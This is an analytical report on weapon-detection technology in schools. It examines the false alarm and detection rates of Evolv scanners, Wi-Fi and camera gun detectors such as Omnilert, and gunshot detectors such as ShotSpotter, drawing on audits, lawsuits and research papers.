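Evolv did not admit wrongdoing. In its announcement, Evolv (2024) said that it disagreed with the allegations and was pleased that the agency "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology." Its interim chief executive added that the inquiry was about past marketing language. The order leaves the scanner on the market, but the complaint criticized the product as well as its marketing, alleging that the scanner was unreliable at average settings. No court decided whether that allegation was true.

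### Why most schools kept the scanners

Blad reports that five of the 65 districts canceled after getting the offer. Most other customers had no such option, and many said they were satisfied. Columbus, Ohio, told a local station that students and visitors had been trying to bring in fewer guns since it installed the scanners in February 2023. In Louisville, Kentucky, the school district said nothing had changed and kept installing scanners in its middle schools.

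Cera and Koppelman collected most of these statements. They wrote for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund had bet that Evolv's shares would rise, so they had a reason to look for satisfied customers. But they also report that weapons incidents at secondary schools in Alexandria, Virginia, fell 71 percent during a pilot of the scanners. In nearby Prince William County, they report, the scanners found no guns in their first year, and the number of other weapons fell 72 percent from the year before.

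Deterrence could explain these declines, which would make them the best argument for scanners. A school that starts searching everyone should normally find more weapons, even if students bring no more than before. But the count would also fall if the scanners missed knives. Neither district reported a comparison with similar schools without scanners, and numbers this small can vary a lot from year to year.

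A school's satisfaction with its scanners is weak evidence about the detection rate, because staff notice false alarms every morning but learn of a missed knife only if someone uses it or a teacher finds it. Lawrence Fernandez, the security director of Madera Unified School District, told Cera and Koppelman that he had law enforcement officers walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable." He was satisfied with the results, though he said that certain small knives could get through on lighter settings. That is a better check than most buyers make, but he did not give the number of attempts or misses.

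Salt Lake City used the scanners at its high schools for a year, then the school board voted to stop paying for staff to run them. Only one high school still had them in late 2024, staffed by existing employees. The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. They detected five knives and repeatedly raised false alarms over laptops, according to district data that NBC Chicago obtained.

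### Alarm rates, and the comparison with metal detectors

Cera and Koppelman obtained the largest public set of school records, from Dorchester County, Maryland, through a public records request. Over seven months, Evolv scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff verified 123 weapons, including guns and knives. About 1 alert in 270 was correct. The false positive rate was about 23 percent, more than five times the subway's.

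Evolv's marketing gives a much lower false alarm rate. *Champaign Unit 4 School District*, a company case study of an Illinois customer, states that the district's false alarm rate was more than 50 percent with walk-through metal detectors and 5 percent with Evolv, without any loss of detection.

| Where | Machine | Share of harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 2024 | Evolv | 4.3% |
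| Dorchester County schools | Evolv | 23% |
| Utica, before the stabbing | Evolv | about 25% |
| Utica, after staff raised the sensitivity | Evolv | 50% |
| Champaign schools, according to Evolv | Evolv | 5% |
| Champaign schools, according to Evolv | Metal detectors | more than 50% |

The same model of scanner has false alarm rates from about 4 to 50 percent. In Utica, a change in the sensitivity setting alone doubled the rate. What people carry probably matters a great deal too, since most students have a laptop and most subway riders in summer do not. Procedures also differ. Schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they pass, and the Granite district in Utah sends the laptops along a conveyor belt. These procedures reduce false alarms, but students must take things out of their bags, as they would for a metal detector.

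Some of the spread may come from differing definitions. A "false alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless people the scanner flags or the share of alerts that are wrong. Dorchester County's rate was 23 percent by the first definition and 99.6 percent by the second.

None of this shows whether the new scanners are better than metal detectors. A fair test would send the same people and bags, with the same hidden weapons, through both machines and report detection and false alarms together. Nobody appears to have published such a test. According to a footnote in an Evolv brochure, the company's figures for schools come from internal tests and tests it commissioned, in controlled environments, and can vary with the sensitivity setting. Districts and hospitals do not appear to have published alarm rates for 2025 or 2026, even though the scanners record their alerts.

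The evidence for the scanners is stronger on speed. Evolv has said that the Express can screen 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times as many as a metal detector. In an Alexandria survey of almost 1,900 students, parents, staff and residents, 84 percent disagreed that screening took too long. But at Dorchester County's alarm rate, guards would have to search more than 800 of every 3,600 people, so the line would move only as fast as the guards could work. A parent in Utah told KSL that the scanners had sometimes made her children late to class.

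Faster scanners cost more than traditional metal detectors. According to EFF, a typical Evolv contract costs five times as much. Some options are priced between the two, such as OpenGate, a pair of poles that students walk between. Hempfield Area School District in western Pennsylvania paid about $18,000 for each OpenGate, Reese (2024) reported in *Hempfield Area votes to spend $100K to double its weapons detector devices*.

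### The Wi-Fi trial at Hempfield

In December 2025, Hempfield also joined a pilot of Wi-AI, a newer kind of hidden-weapon detector from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, wrote that the company expected 15 districts to take part. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the path of Wi-Fi signals. Software looks for patterns associated with weapons and can alert staff by text or email.

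CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told CBS News that the model was 95 percent accurate in the company's testing, with a false positive rate of about 4 percent. It could have become the high school's main security system if it had reached 95 percent there, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local station, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." The model had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026).

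The 95 percent accuracy target was a poor one because accuracy usually means the share of all people, armed and unarmed, whom a system classifies correctly. In the hypothetical school, where 1 entry in 90,000 involves a gun, a scanner that never raised an alert would be more than 99.99 percent accurate. The 4 percent false positive rate is more informative. It matches the rate of the hypothetical scanner, which raised 40 false alarms a day, so Wi-AI would have raised just as many there even if it had performed as well as the company said.

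Smith said Hempfield was a test site rather than an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the results. Wi-Fi signals reflect off walls, lockers and crowds, so a system that works in a laboratory may well perform poorly in a busy lobby. CurvePoint has not announced a date for regular use.

The district handled the trial well because it did not rely on Wi-AI for security, kept its OpenGate scanners, and will get its money back. It had already decided in September to buy OpenGate scanners for all five of its elementary schools with $121,000 from a federal grant, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). Other districts can learn only that there were too many false alarms, because neither the district nor CurvePoint appears to have published the number.

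### Guns that scanners have found

Scanners do find guns. Police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old student on March 6, 2026, after an "AI detector" identified a loaded handgun in his backpack, according to a local news report that Blad cites. Her article does not name the brand, but the detector was probably a walk-through scanner, since camera software like the Omnilert system that missed the gun at Antioch High School the year before cannot detect a gun inside a backpack. Nashville schools had reportedly found six guns by that month, but how staff found the other five is unclear.

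In one week of November 2024, Evolv scanners identified guns at schools in Champaign, Pittsburgh and Kentucky, Cera and Koppelman write, but the Pittsburgh school failed to confiscate the weapon. In April 2024, a student at a Dallas school walked through metal detectors and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed "human error." A year later, a student at the same school opened a locked side door for another student, who shot and wounded four people.

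These cases are a reason to take scanners seriously, but as with the subway trial, we cannot calculate a detection rate from them because nobody counted the guns that got through. They also show how much depends on the people at the entrance and on the building's other doors.

### What to ask before buying

A supplier's certificates do not settle most of what a district needs to know, and a good demonstration settles even less. The district should get written answers to at least these questions:

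- What share of small pistols, larger guns and knives did the scanner detect, and at which sensitivity setting? The district should ask for the complete test report and find out who designed the test, paid for it and edited the results.
- At that same setting, what share of students did it flag in a school where most of them carry laptops? Did they have to take the laptops out?
- How many people does each entrance need? The Granite district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff. Over four years, the guards would cost more than three times as much as the machines.
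- Who acts when the light turns red? Letchner, in *SPS Weapons Detector Pilot Questions*, asked this about the scanners that Seattle is about to try at two high schools, along with whether those staff may search a student's clothing and what training they have in calming a confrontation.
- Can the district leave the contract, and does it get a refund if the scanner performs badly in its own building? Hempfield had that protection. Evolv's school customers generally had multi-year contracts, and some could leave only because the FTC intervened.

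A district should also require the supplier to hand over its records, preferably from other customers before the purchase and from the district's own entrances afterward. The equipment already collects much of the necessary data. In Evolv's *Rural Nebraska Winnebago Public Schools Improves School Security*, an administrator says he can see how many students pass in each five-minute interval, when alerts occurred and at what sensitivity. Staff should add what they found in the search after each alert, so that the district can calculate the false positive rate and the precision at each setting. The district should also log every weapon found inside the building after its owner came through the scanner, since those are the only misses it will see in ordinary use.

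To estimate the detection rate, staff have to carry test weapons through the scanner in the bags and at the pace of a normal morning. A handful of attempts is not enough, because a scanner that detects a certain pistol 92 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance of catching it ten times in a row. Staff need 59 attempts without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the scanner detects the pistol at least 95 percent of the time. The result holds only for that pistol and that sensitivity setting, so if someone later lowers the sensitivity to shorten the line, the school has to test again.

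## Cameras that look for guns

A walk-through scanner checks each student once, at the door. Gun-detection software checks video from every connected camera all day, so it can catch someone who came in through a side door or is standing in the parking lot with a rifle. But it can detect only a visible gun, and any frame it checks could trigger a false alarm.

### From video to alert

Suppliers rarely publish how their software works. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, cited earlier for its weapon detector, comes with its full source code and shows the usual steps in such software.

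The software first samples the video. In the paper's stress test, the camera supplied 30 frames a second, and the system examined about 10 of them while running every detector at once on a laptop. Skipping the rest does little harm, since a gun in view for one second still appears in about 10 of the frames examined.

Next, the software looks for objects in each frame. It shrinks the image to 640 by 640 pixels and divides it into a grid. For each part of the grid, a neural network proposes boxes that may contain a weapon and gives each box a score. If several boxes overlap on the same object, the software usually keeps the highest-scoring one. Omnilert's product searches each frame for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner.

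Scores vary widely between detectors. *Confidence-Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (Jadhav, Karekar and colleagues, 2025) compares four detectors trained on the same images. On one picture of a weapon, three of them gave scores of 0.81, 0.42 and 0.30, and the fourth found nothing. The multi-task system ignores any weapon that scores below 0.7, so at that setting only one of the four would have raised an alert.

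The software then waits to see whether the box stays in roughly the same place over several frames. This removes mistakes that last only an instant, such as a glint on a phone. In the multi-task paper's tests on fire and smoke, adding the wait and other filters cut false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, and the system still caught 23 of 24 fires. The researchers did not run that comparison for weapons. In the Krakow study, a longer wait made the software miss the pistol in most frames. The wait also delays confirmation. In the multi-task system's demonstration clip, the software took 3.2 seconds to confirm a weapon in view.

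Finally, the software sends the detection to a person. To avoid sending hundreds of alerts about the same gun, the multi-task system holds back repeat alarms from one camera for a set period. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that its system sends a picture, a short video, and the names of the camera and building. He said that detection takes less than a second and that in most cases an emergency response begins within 20 seconds (Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). Baltimore County, Maryland, chose to have Omnilert review the detections, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023).

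### Guns the software cannot detect

Cameras cannot show a pistol in a backpack or under a jacket, and a holster leaves little more than the grip in view. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that shooters often hide their weapons and take them out just before using them. Some attackers walk in with their guns out, however, so his conclusion that the software has "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting is too strong. Sean Braisted, a spokesman for Nashville's schools, said that Omnilert would have raised an alert at the city's Covenant School, where an armed intruder killed six people in 2023. Nobody has tested that claim, but the software has the most time to help in attacks like that one, where the gun is visible from the start.

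Distance also limits detection. A camera with a 90-degree view captures an area 30 feet wide at a distance of 15 feet. In an image 640 pixels wide, an eight-inch pistol held sideways at that distance is about 14 pixels long. At 60 feet, it is fewer than 4 pixels long. A commercial product can do better by examining the image at full size or in pieces, but that takes more computing for every camera. A buyer should ask how far away the software can reliably detect a pistol on the district's own cameras.

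Both limits came up after the 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert and turned it on in all its schools the previous February, Musa reports. Braisted said the software missed the pistol because the shooter was too far away, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert said the gun was never visible to its software.

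In a later statement to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said that the district or the school had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria, where the shooting happened. That camera pointed at another part of the room, and as far as the company knew, the student had kept the gun hidden until he opened fire. After the shooting, the software on that camera flagged police officers' guns.

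Each side has a reason to prefer its own explanation. If the gun was too far away, the software was too weak for the room, and if no connected camera pointed at it, the district had connected too few cameras. The alerts on the officers show that the software was running, but they are weak evidence of how well it detects a student's pistol, because officers searching a school keep their guns out, often for many minutes. A student wounded in the shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, distance and lighting limit its software (Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*).

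A building's detection rate is the chance that a drawn gun comes into a connected camera's view, multiplied by the software's detection rate. If the gun is equally likely to appear on any one camera, software that detects 90 percent of visible guns but runs on a quarter of the cameras detects about 23 percent. Nashville has since connected more cameras and installed Evolv scanners in its middle and high schools.

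Even with more cameras, there would not have been enough time to respond. The Antioch shooter fired all 10 shots in 17 seconds, less than the 20 seconds that Fraser gave for starting a response. An alert could still have told the police which room to go to.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually report precision and recall, or the detection rate. The tests in recent papers look very little like an ordinary school day.

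The multi-task paper, from July 2026, has one of the larger tests. Its detector puts all weapons, including rifles, knives and baseball bats, in a single class. It reached 94.3 percent precision and 90.2 percent recall on 2,191 test images, which the researchers set aside from a merged collection of 14,336. The paper's conclusion gives the miss rate as about 7 percent, but a recall of 90.2 percent means the detector missed nearly 10 percent of weapons.

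The 444 test images that show no weapon are difficult because they come from a collection of people holding phones, wallets, bank cards and banknotes. The researchers kept such images in the training set to teach the detector what is not a weapon. But the test has no prop swords or umbrellas, and it uses still images rather than hours of video. The researchers also don't report separate results for guns, so a school cannot tell how many of the missed weapons were pistols.

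Video is a harder test. In *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) used one model to decide whether a clip contained a gun and a second to find the gun in the clips that passed. On clips staged by actors and filmed with good cameras, several versions of the first model made no mistakes. On real security footage, the best version was 92 percent accurate, with 89 percent precision and 96 percent recall, and the worst was 66 percent accurate. Existing video models, trained to recognize actions such as walking or playing sports, were 65 to 85 percent accurate on the real footage.

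The real footage came from a collection of only 100 clips, half of them with guns, and the researchers used many of the clips for training. The best model's percentages are consistent with a test in which it missed 1 of 26 clips with guns and wrongly flagged 3 of 24 without guns. That is a false positive rate of 12.5 percent, but with so few clips the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 percent.

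The four-detector study by Jadhav and colleagues shows how a test without harmless images can make the wrong design look best. The researchers combined the detectors in several ways and got the best results by keeping the highest score that any of them gave. This raised mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all score settings, from 0.814 for the best single detector to 0.838. But all 1,547 test images are listed under a type of weapon, and when nearly every image contains a weapon, the most confident detector is usually right. In a school hallway, the same rule would turn a confident mistake by any one detector into an alert.

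Some researchers try to reduce mistakes by also analyzing a person's posture. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues found that a basic detector mistook a phone and an infrared thermometer for guns. In one of their examples, adding the positions of a student's joints stopped the software from labeling a book as a gun. In another, it helped the software find a gun that the detector had missed because the image was poor. These examples are single pictures, and only 50 of the 9,500 images they collected were labeled harmless. Posture can also contribute to false alarms. Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the one at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County partly to the angle and position of a student's hand.

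### The same detector in a quiet hallway

The July 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how such a detector would perform on a camera that almost never has a gun in view. The paper does not report the number of false detections, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If the test images have as many weapons per image as the whole collection, they contain about 1,920 weapons. The detector found 90.2 percent of them, or about 1,740. Since 94.3 percent of its detections were correct, it must also have made about 105 false ones, or roughly one for every 20 images.

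If a hallway camera's software examined one frame a second, it would check 28,800 frames in an eight-hour school day. If one frame in 20 produced a false detection, the software would make about 1,400 false detections a day.

That is much too pessimistic, because most hallway frames show empty floor or students with nothing in their hands. Suppose a typical frame is 100 times less likely than a test image to cause a false detection, which leaves about 14 false detections a day. If waiting for several frames removes 12 out of 13 of these, as the filters did for fire and smoke, the camera would raise about one false alarm a day, and a school with 40 cameras would get about 40.

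At the federal rate, a school of 1,000 students finds a student with a gun once in ten years. Even if every such student took the gun out in front of a camera, each of the 40 cameras would capture a gun about once in 400 years. The system would raise roughly 75,000 false alarms for every real gun.

The factor of 100 is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it. The test is too small to replace the guess with a measurement. Even a perfect score on 444 harmless images would establish, with 95 percent confidence, only that a detector is wrong on fewer than about 1 image in 150. To raise no more than one false alarm per camera in a school year, it would have to be wrong on fewer than 1 frame in 5 million. Only long recordings from ordinary cameras can show whether a product is that accurate, and they do not need to contain guns, because the aim is to count false alarms.

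### Baltimore County's record

Baltimore County's public schools have run Omnilert on such cameras since late 2023. By spring 2024 the software covered all 165 schools and more than 7,000 cameras. The state's inspector general for education examined the system after the Kenwood incident and reported in November 2025. Matthews writes that Omnilert's monitoring had screened out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it passed on to the school system over two years required telling the police. The Baltimore Banner puts the number of alerts passed on in the thousands.

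Overall, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the objects the software flagged led to a call to the police. A lawsuit that four Kenwood students filed in November 2026 cites the inspector general's report to support its claim that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures do not quite show that, because some alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a replica is still a false alarm in the sense that nobody was in danger, but the software identified the shape correctly, and better software would probably flag the replica too.

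A call to the police also does not prove that there was a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police went to Parkville High School because of an Omnilert alert, and staff moved students while the officers searched. The officers found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

A district choosing a system needs to know how many false alarms to expect per camera, but neither news account of the report gives that number. The table estimates it from two interpretations of "thousands" of alerts. The estimates assume that 7,000 cameras ran for 18 months, from spring 2024 to November 2025, and that nearly all the alerts were false.

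| | 2,000 alerts passed on | 10,000 alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the software flagged | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Time between flagged objects, per camera | 77 days | 15 days |
| Time between alerts passed on, per camera | about 5 years | about 1 year |
| Time between alerts passed on, per school | 45 days | 9 days |
| Alerts that required telling the police | fewer than 20 | fewer than 100 |

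The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras rather than 7,000, which would make the average time between flags on each camera about a third longer. With either count, the software flagged objects far less often than the hallway estimate of one false alarm per camera per day. Omnilert's detector may be much better than the one in the paper, ordinary footage may be easier than the estimate assumed, or the company may have set the threshold for flagging objects so high that the software also misses more guns. The county's figures do not include missed guns, so they are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

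The low share of alerts that went to the police is about what the base rate predicts. The county spends $560,000 a year on monitoring, or about $5.09 per student, which implies 110,000 students. At the federal rate of 10 per 100,000, its schools would find about 11 students with guns a year, and most of those guns would never leave a bag. Even if the cameras had caught all of them for two years, they would account for about 1 percent of 2,000 alerts. So even after Omnilert has reviewed an alert, the probability that it shows a real gun is far below the 20 percent threshold for sending armed police in the earlier table.

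Much earlier, in August 2024, school board member Maggie Domanowski had asked what the cameras had found, WYPR (2024) reported. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, answered that the system was mainly a deterrent and that there was no way to count people who might have behaved differently without it. She offered a report on false alarms, such as those over water guns. Deterrence is hard to measure, but a district could publish monthly counts of real guns detected and false alarms per camera.

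### Whether the errors fall unequally

Taki Allen, the student police handcuffed at Kenwood, is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general had also received complaints that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of color. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's report found that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in flagging the potential threat, since the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. The school system also says alerts are "based on objects, not individuals" (Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025)).

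That describes what the software is designed to look for, but it does not show that the software makes errors equally often for everyone. An image of an object in someone's hand also includes the hand, the sleeve and the light on both. A black phone stands out against a white shirt and blends into a dark coat, which could change how often the software mistakes it for a gun or misses a real one. Neither the multi-task paper nor Das and colleagues report errors by skin tone or clothing, and a single incident cannot show a difference in error rates.

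Baltimore County has enough alerts to test whether the software wrongly flags some students more often than others. Reviewers could record skin tone and clothing for 1,000 false alarms and for 1,000 students picked at random from the same cameras at the same times of day. If students in dark coats were 20 percent of the random group but 35 percent of the false alarms, the software would be falsely flagging them at more than twice the rate of other students. The county could repeat the comparison for each neighborhood's schools. It would need strict limits on who sees the footage, because reviewers would be labeling children by appearance.

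Better evidence exists on where schools install surveillance. Ray and Boitey cite a 2025 study that found large, urban high schools with higher shares of minority and low-income students were more likely to have the technology. Those students would face more false alarms even if the software's error rate were the same for everyone. In Baltimore County every school has Omnilert, so such inequality could arise there only through the number and position of the cameras.

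Unequal treatment can also begin after the alert. Davis asked whether the principal would have called for help if Allen and his teammates had been white. A record of which alerts staff reported to the police, and who was in the picture, could help answer that question, which an audit of the software would not.

### Image-and-language models as a second check

An ordinary gun detector draws a box around a suspected gun and gives a confidence score. An image-and-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, could describe what the person in the flagged clip is holding. It could also use the surroundings, such as a stage behind a student with a sword or a marching band around a color guard rifle. A detector that has learned only what weapons look like ignores most of the surroundings.

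Jadhav and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such models still lag behind conventional detectors at detecting objects, but the models have improved quickly since. The comparison also doesn't quite apply to a second check, which only has to judge an object that the detector has already found. That is easier than searching the whole frame, though a 4-pixel pistol at the end of a hallway is just as hard for any model to recognize.

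By the estimate in the table, Baltimore County's software flagged between 50,000 and 250,000 objects, nearly all of them harmless. If a second model correctly rejected 90 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about a tenth as many objects to look at and more time for each. But the model would also reject some real guns, and no reviewer would see them. A cautious district could let the model describe the clips or put the most worrying ones first, without letting it discard any.

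Before the district lets the model discard clips, it should test the model, as it would a human reviewer, on images that the detector has flagged. The test needs many clips of guns as well as many of harmless objects. If the model accepted all 26 gun clips in a test the size of Das and colleagues', it could still be rejecting as many as 1 real gun in 10. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model rejects fewer than 1 in 100, the district would need about 300 gun clips, and the model would have to accept them all. Staff could film these clips with replica guns on the school's own cameras while the building is empty.

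## Gunshot detectors

A gunshot detector can respond only after a shot, whereas camera software can sometimes find a gun before anyone fires it. However, a correct alert from a gunshot detector means that someone has fired a gun. American cities have used outdoor detectors since the 1990s. Most of the public evidence on gunshot detection is about the best-known outdoor system, ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking.

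### How outdoor sensors locate a shot

The blast from a gun spreads in all directions at about 1,100 feet per second. If a microphone on one roof picks it up half a second before a microphone on another, the shooter was 550 feet closer to the first. The points on the map that fit this description form a curve. A third microphone adds a second curve, and the shooter was where the two cross. If the curves cross twice, a fourth microphone shows which crossing is right.

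Echoes complicate this, because a blast that bounces off a building arrives late and makes the shooter seem farther away. ShotSpotter therefore installs more microphones than the geometry requires and looks for the largest set of arrival times that fit a single location. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, who all worked for the company, explain this method in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021).

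Software then estimates whether the sound was a gunshot. It turns two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest microphones into an image, and an image classifier scores both. Each image also shows the locations of recent incidents nearby and the time. The classifier might therefore be more likely to mistake a firecracker for a gunshot on a block with many recent alerts, though the paper does not report how much these features matter. It was trained on sounds labeled by human reviewers, who usually had no shell casing or video to check their labels against.

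Finally, one of the company's reviewers listens to the recording, examines the waveform and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. Police departments did this review themselves until the company opened its own center in 2011, according to *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024). The software was trained on reviewers' judgments, so it probably makes some of the same mistakes they do.

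In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired 162 single shots and short bursts from three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places around the city. The city's gunshot detection system detected all 162 and located 96.9 percent of them within 25 meters (about 82 feet). Light wind and unusually closely spaced microphones may have helped. The test did not include fireworks, so it did not measure false alarms.

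In Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter covered about three square miles for a year from December 2022. It sent alerts for only 26 of the 52 known shootings in which someone was wounded or killed, while residents called 911 about 50, according to *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024). Human error or equipment failure explains eight of the misses. Some of the others may have happened inside buildings or cars, where outdoor microphones are unlikely to pick up a shot. A city network around a school would therefore probably miss a shooting in the school's hallways.

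### Detectors inside buildings

A school that wants to detect indoor gunfire needs its own sensors, usually in each hallway and large room because walls muffle the sound. The nearest sensor generally responds first, so finding the shooter is simple. It is harder to tell a gunshot from a locker slamming or a balloon popping a few feet from a sensor.

Some indoor detectors look for the muzzle flash, which is brightest in the infrared, as well as the sound. The light reaches the sensor almost instantly, and the sound of a gun 30 feet away follows about 27 milliseconds later. A detector that requires both will ignore a popping balloon or a camera flash. Detectors can also measure the sudden jump in air pressure, which is steeper for a gunshot than for most things people drop or slam. A sensor that measures only pressure spikes does not have to record conversations, which is an advantage in a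 school.

Requiring a second sign, such as a muzzle flash, can also make a detector miss a shot. A flash sensor needs a view of the muzzle or its reflection, so it may miss a shooter around a corner or one whose suppressor hides most of the flash. Some products might send an alert on sound alone when no flash is detected, which would again allow false alarms from popping balloons. A buyer should ask whether a product does this.

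Results from city streets do not carry over to a hallway, so a district needs an independent test of the indoor product. Blanks are safer than live rounds, but Piza and colleagues note that they produce a different waveform. Police could instead fire live rounds into a bullet trap, as they did outdoors in Pittsburgh, in an empty school with classroom doors open and then closed. To count false alarms, the district could run the detectors silently through several months of ordinary school days. Staff could tell within minutes whether nearly any alert was real, because a shot in a hallway usually leaves a bullet hole and witnesses.

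### The New York audit

Police often cannot tell whether a gunshot alert on a city street was correct. According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, officers responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 of them, or 13 percent, as shootings, based on evidence such as a casing, a victim, a video or a witness. They classed 47 as unfounded, a category that includes firecrackers. They classed the other 771 as unconfirmed, meaning that they found too little evidence to show that anyone had fired.

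Precision was therefore between 13 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95 percent, if every one was a real shot. Officers can easily fail to find evidence of real gunfire. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) lists SoundThinking's explanations, including that shooters pick up their casings, witnesses leave, and officers arrive late or have little time to search. Revolvers also do not eject casings.

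Both sides have ignored this uncertainty. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), New York City Comptroller Brad Lander said that "false positives" sent police out nearly 87 percent of the time, a figure that counts all 771 unconfirmed alerts as false. (His office returned the renewal because of procedural flaws, not the audit.) SoundThinking argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, which assumes that the alert is correct.

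The common claim that most gunfire goes unreported can also rest on the assumption that every detector alert was a real shot. In Washington and Oakland, only 12 percent of the gunfire that detectors reported led to a 911 call. Piza and colleagues point out that research of this kind makes that assumption.

Cook and Soliman separated the reports in Durham's records by source, which allows a rough estimate of how many unconfirmed alerts were false. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts.

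| Source of the report | Reports | Confirmed as gunfire | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| 911 only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

If every incident that both sources reported was real gunfire, officers find evidence of about 44 percent of real shots. If they find evidence just as often when only ShotSpotter reports a real shot, the 9 percent confirmation rate for ShotSpotter-only alerts means that about 20 percent of them were real.

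The true share could be higher, because shots that nobody phones in probably leave less evidence. It could also be lower, because residents and software can both mistake the same fireworks for gunfire. Cook and Soliman concluded that they could not estimate how many alarms were false.

The New York police say ShotSpotter should not be judged by the share of its alerts that are confirmed as shootings. They say later investigation may confirm more shootings, but they do not track whether it does. They also argue that alerts bring help to victims sooner, protect officers and give a more accurate location than a 911 call alone.

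The audit supports part of the argument about speed. In June 2023, officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Publicly available figures put the difference at five minutes, but they compared alerts with all kinds of critical 911 calls.

The police reply that the comparison leaves out the time residents take to call. In Kansas City, alerts came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. If New York is similar, the real advantage of the alerts is about three minutes. Nobody called 911 for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

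However, officers also spent about 427 hours that month investigating alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if they went in pairs. The auditors recommended a fuller evaluation before the contract's renewal in December 2024, but the police said it could not be done in time.

### How the contract measures performance

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to score at least 90 percent on this formula:

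performance = published incidents / (published incidents + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published incidents are all alerts the company sends to police, whether or not anyone fired a gun. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings that the sensors did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the system detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else.

In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 published incidents, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, for a score of 105 / 135, or 78 percent. If the company had also sent 100 false alerts that month, the score would have risen to 205 / 235, or 87 percent. With 165 false alerts, it would have reached the target of 90 percent exactly, at 270 / 300, and the police would have made 165 more unnecessary trips.

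The formula counts unconfirmed alerts as successes but only confirmed shootings as misses. A true detection rate would count only confirmed shootings in both places. The audit does not give the number of Manhattan alerts confirmed that month, but 8 to 20 percent of alerts across the city were confirmed in the months it sampled. At those rates, 8 to 21 of Manhattan's 105 alerts would have been confirmed, and ShotSpotter would have detected about 22 to 41 percent of the borough's confirmed outdoor shootings. Durham's figure for all confirmed gunfire was 60 percent.

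If ShotSpotter misses the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, New York City gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The formula does not penalize false alerts. In the first half of 2023, the company scored above 90 percent in every borough, while police confirmed 8 to 13 percent of its alerts. These figures do not show that the company sent extra alerts to reach the target. If it had, Manhattan would be unlikely to have missed the target in six of the last ten months of 2022.

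A school can avoid this problem if its contract sets both a minimum detection rate, measured with test shots, and a maximum number of false alarms per year, with a refund if the supplier exceeds that maximum.

### Arrests, response times and deaths

Chicago's results were close to New York's. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of a Gun-Related* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9 percent. The deputy inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, said the study was about "operational value," not accuracy.

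In a partly randomized experiment in Philadelphia, researchers added gunshot sensors from a company other than ShotSpotter to 17 surveillance camera sites and left 17 others without them. Over eight months, police responses to gunshot incidents rose 259 percent around the sites with sensors, but confirmed gun crimes did not rise significantly compared with the other sites. Either most of the extra alerts were false or the shots left no evidence for officers to find.

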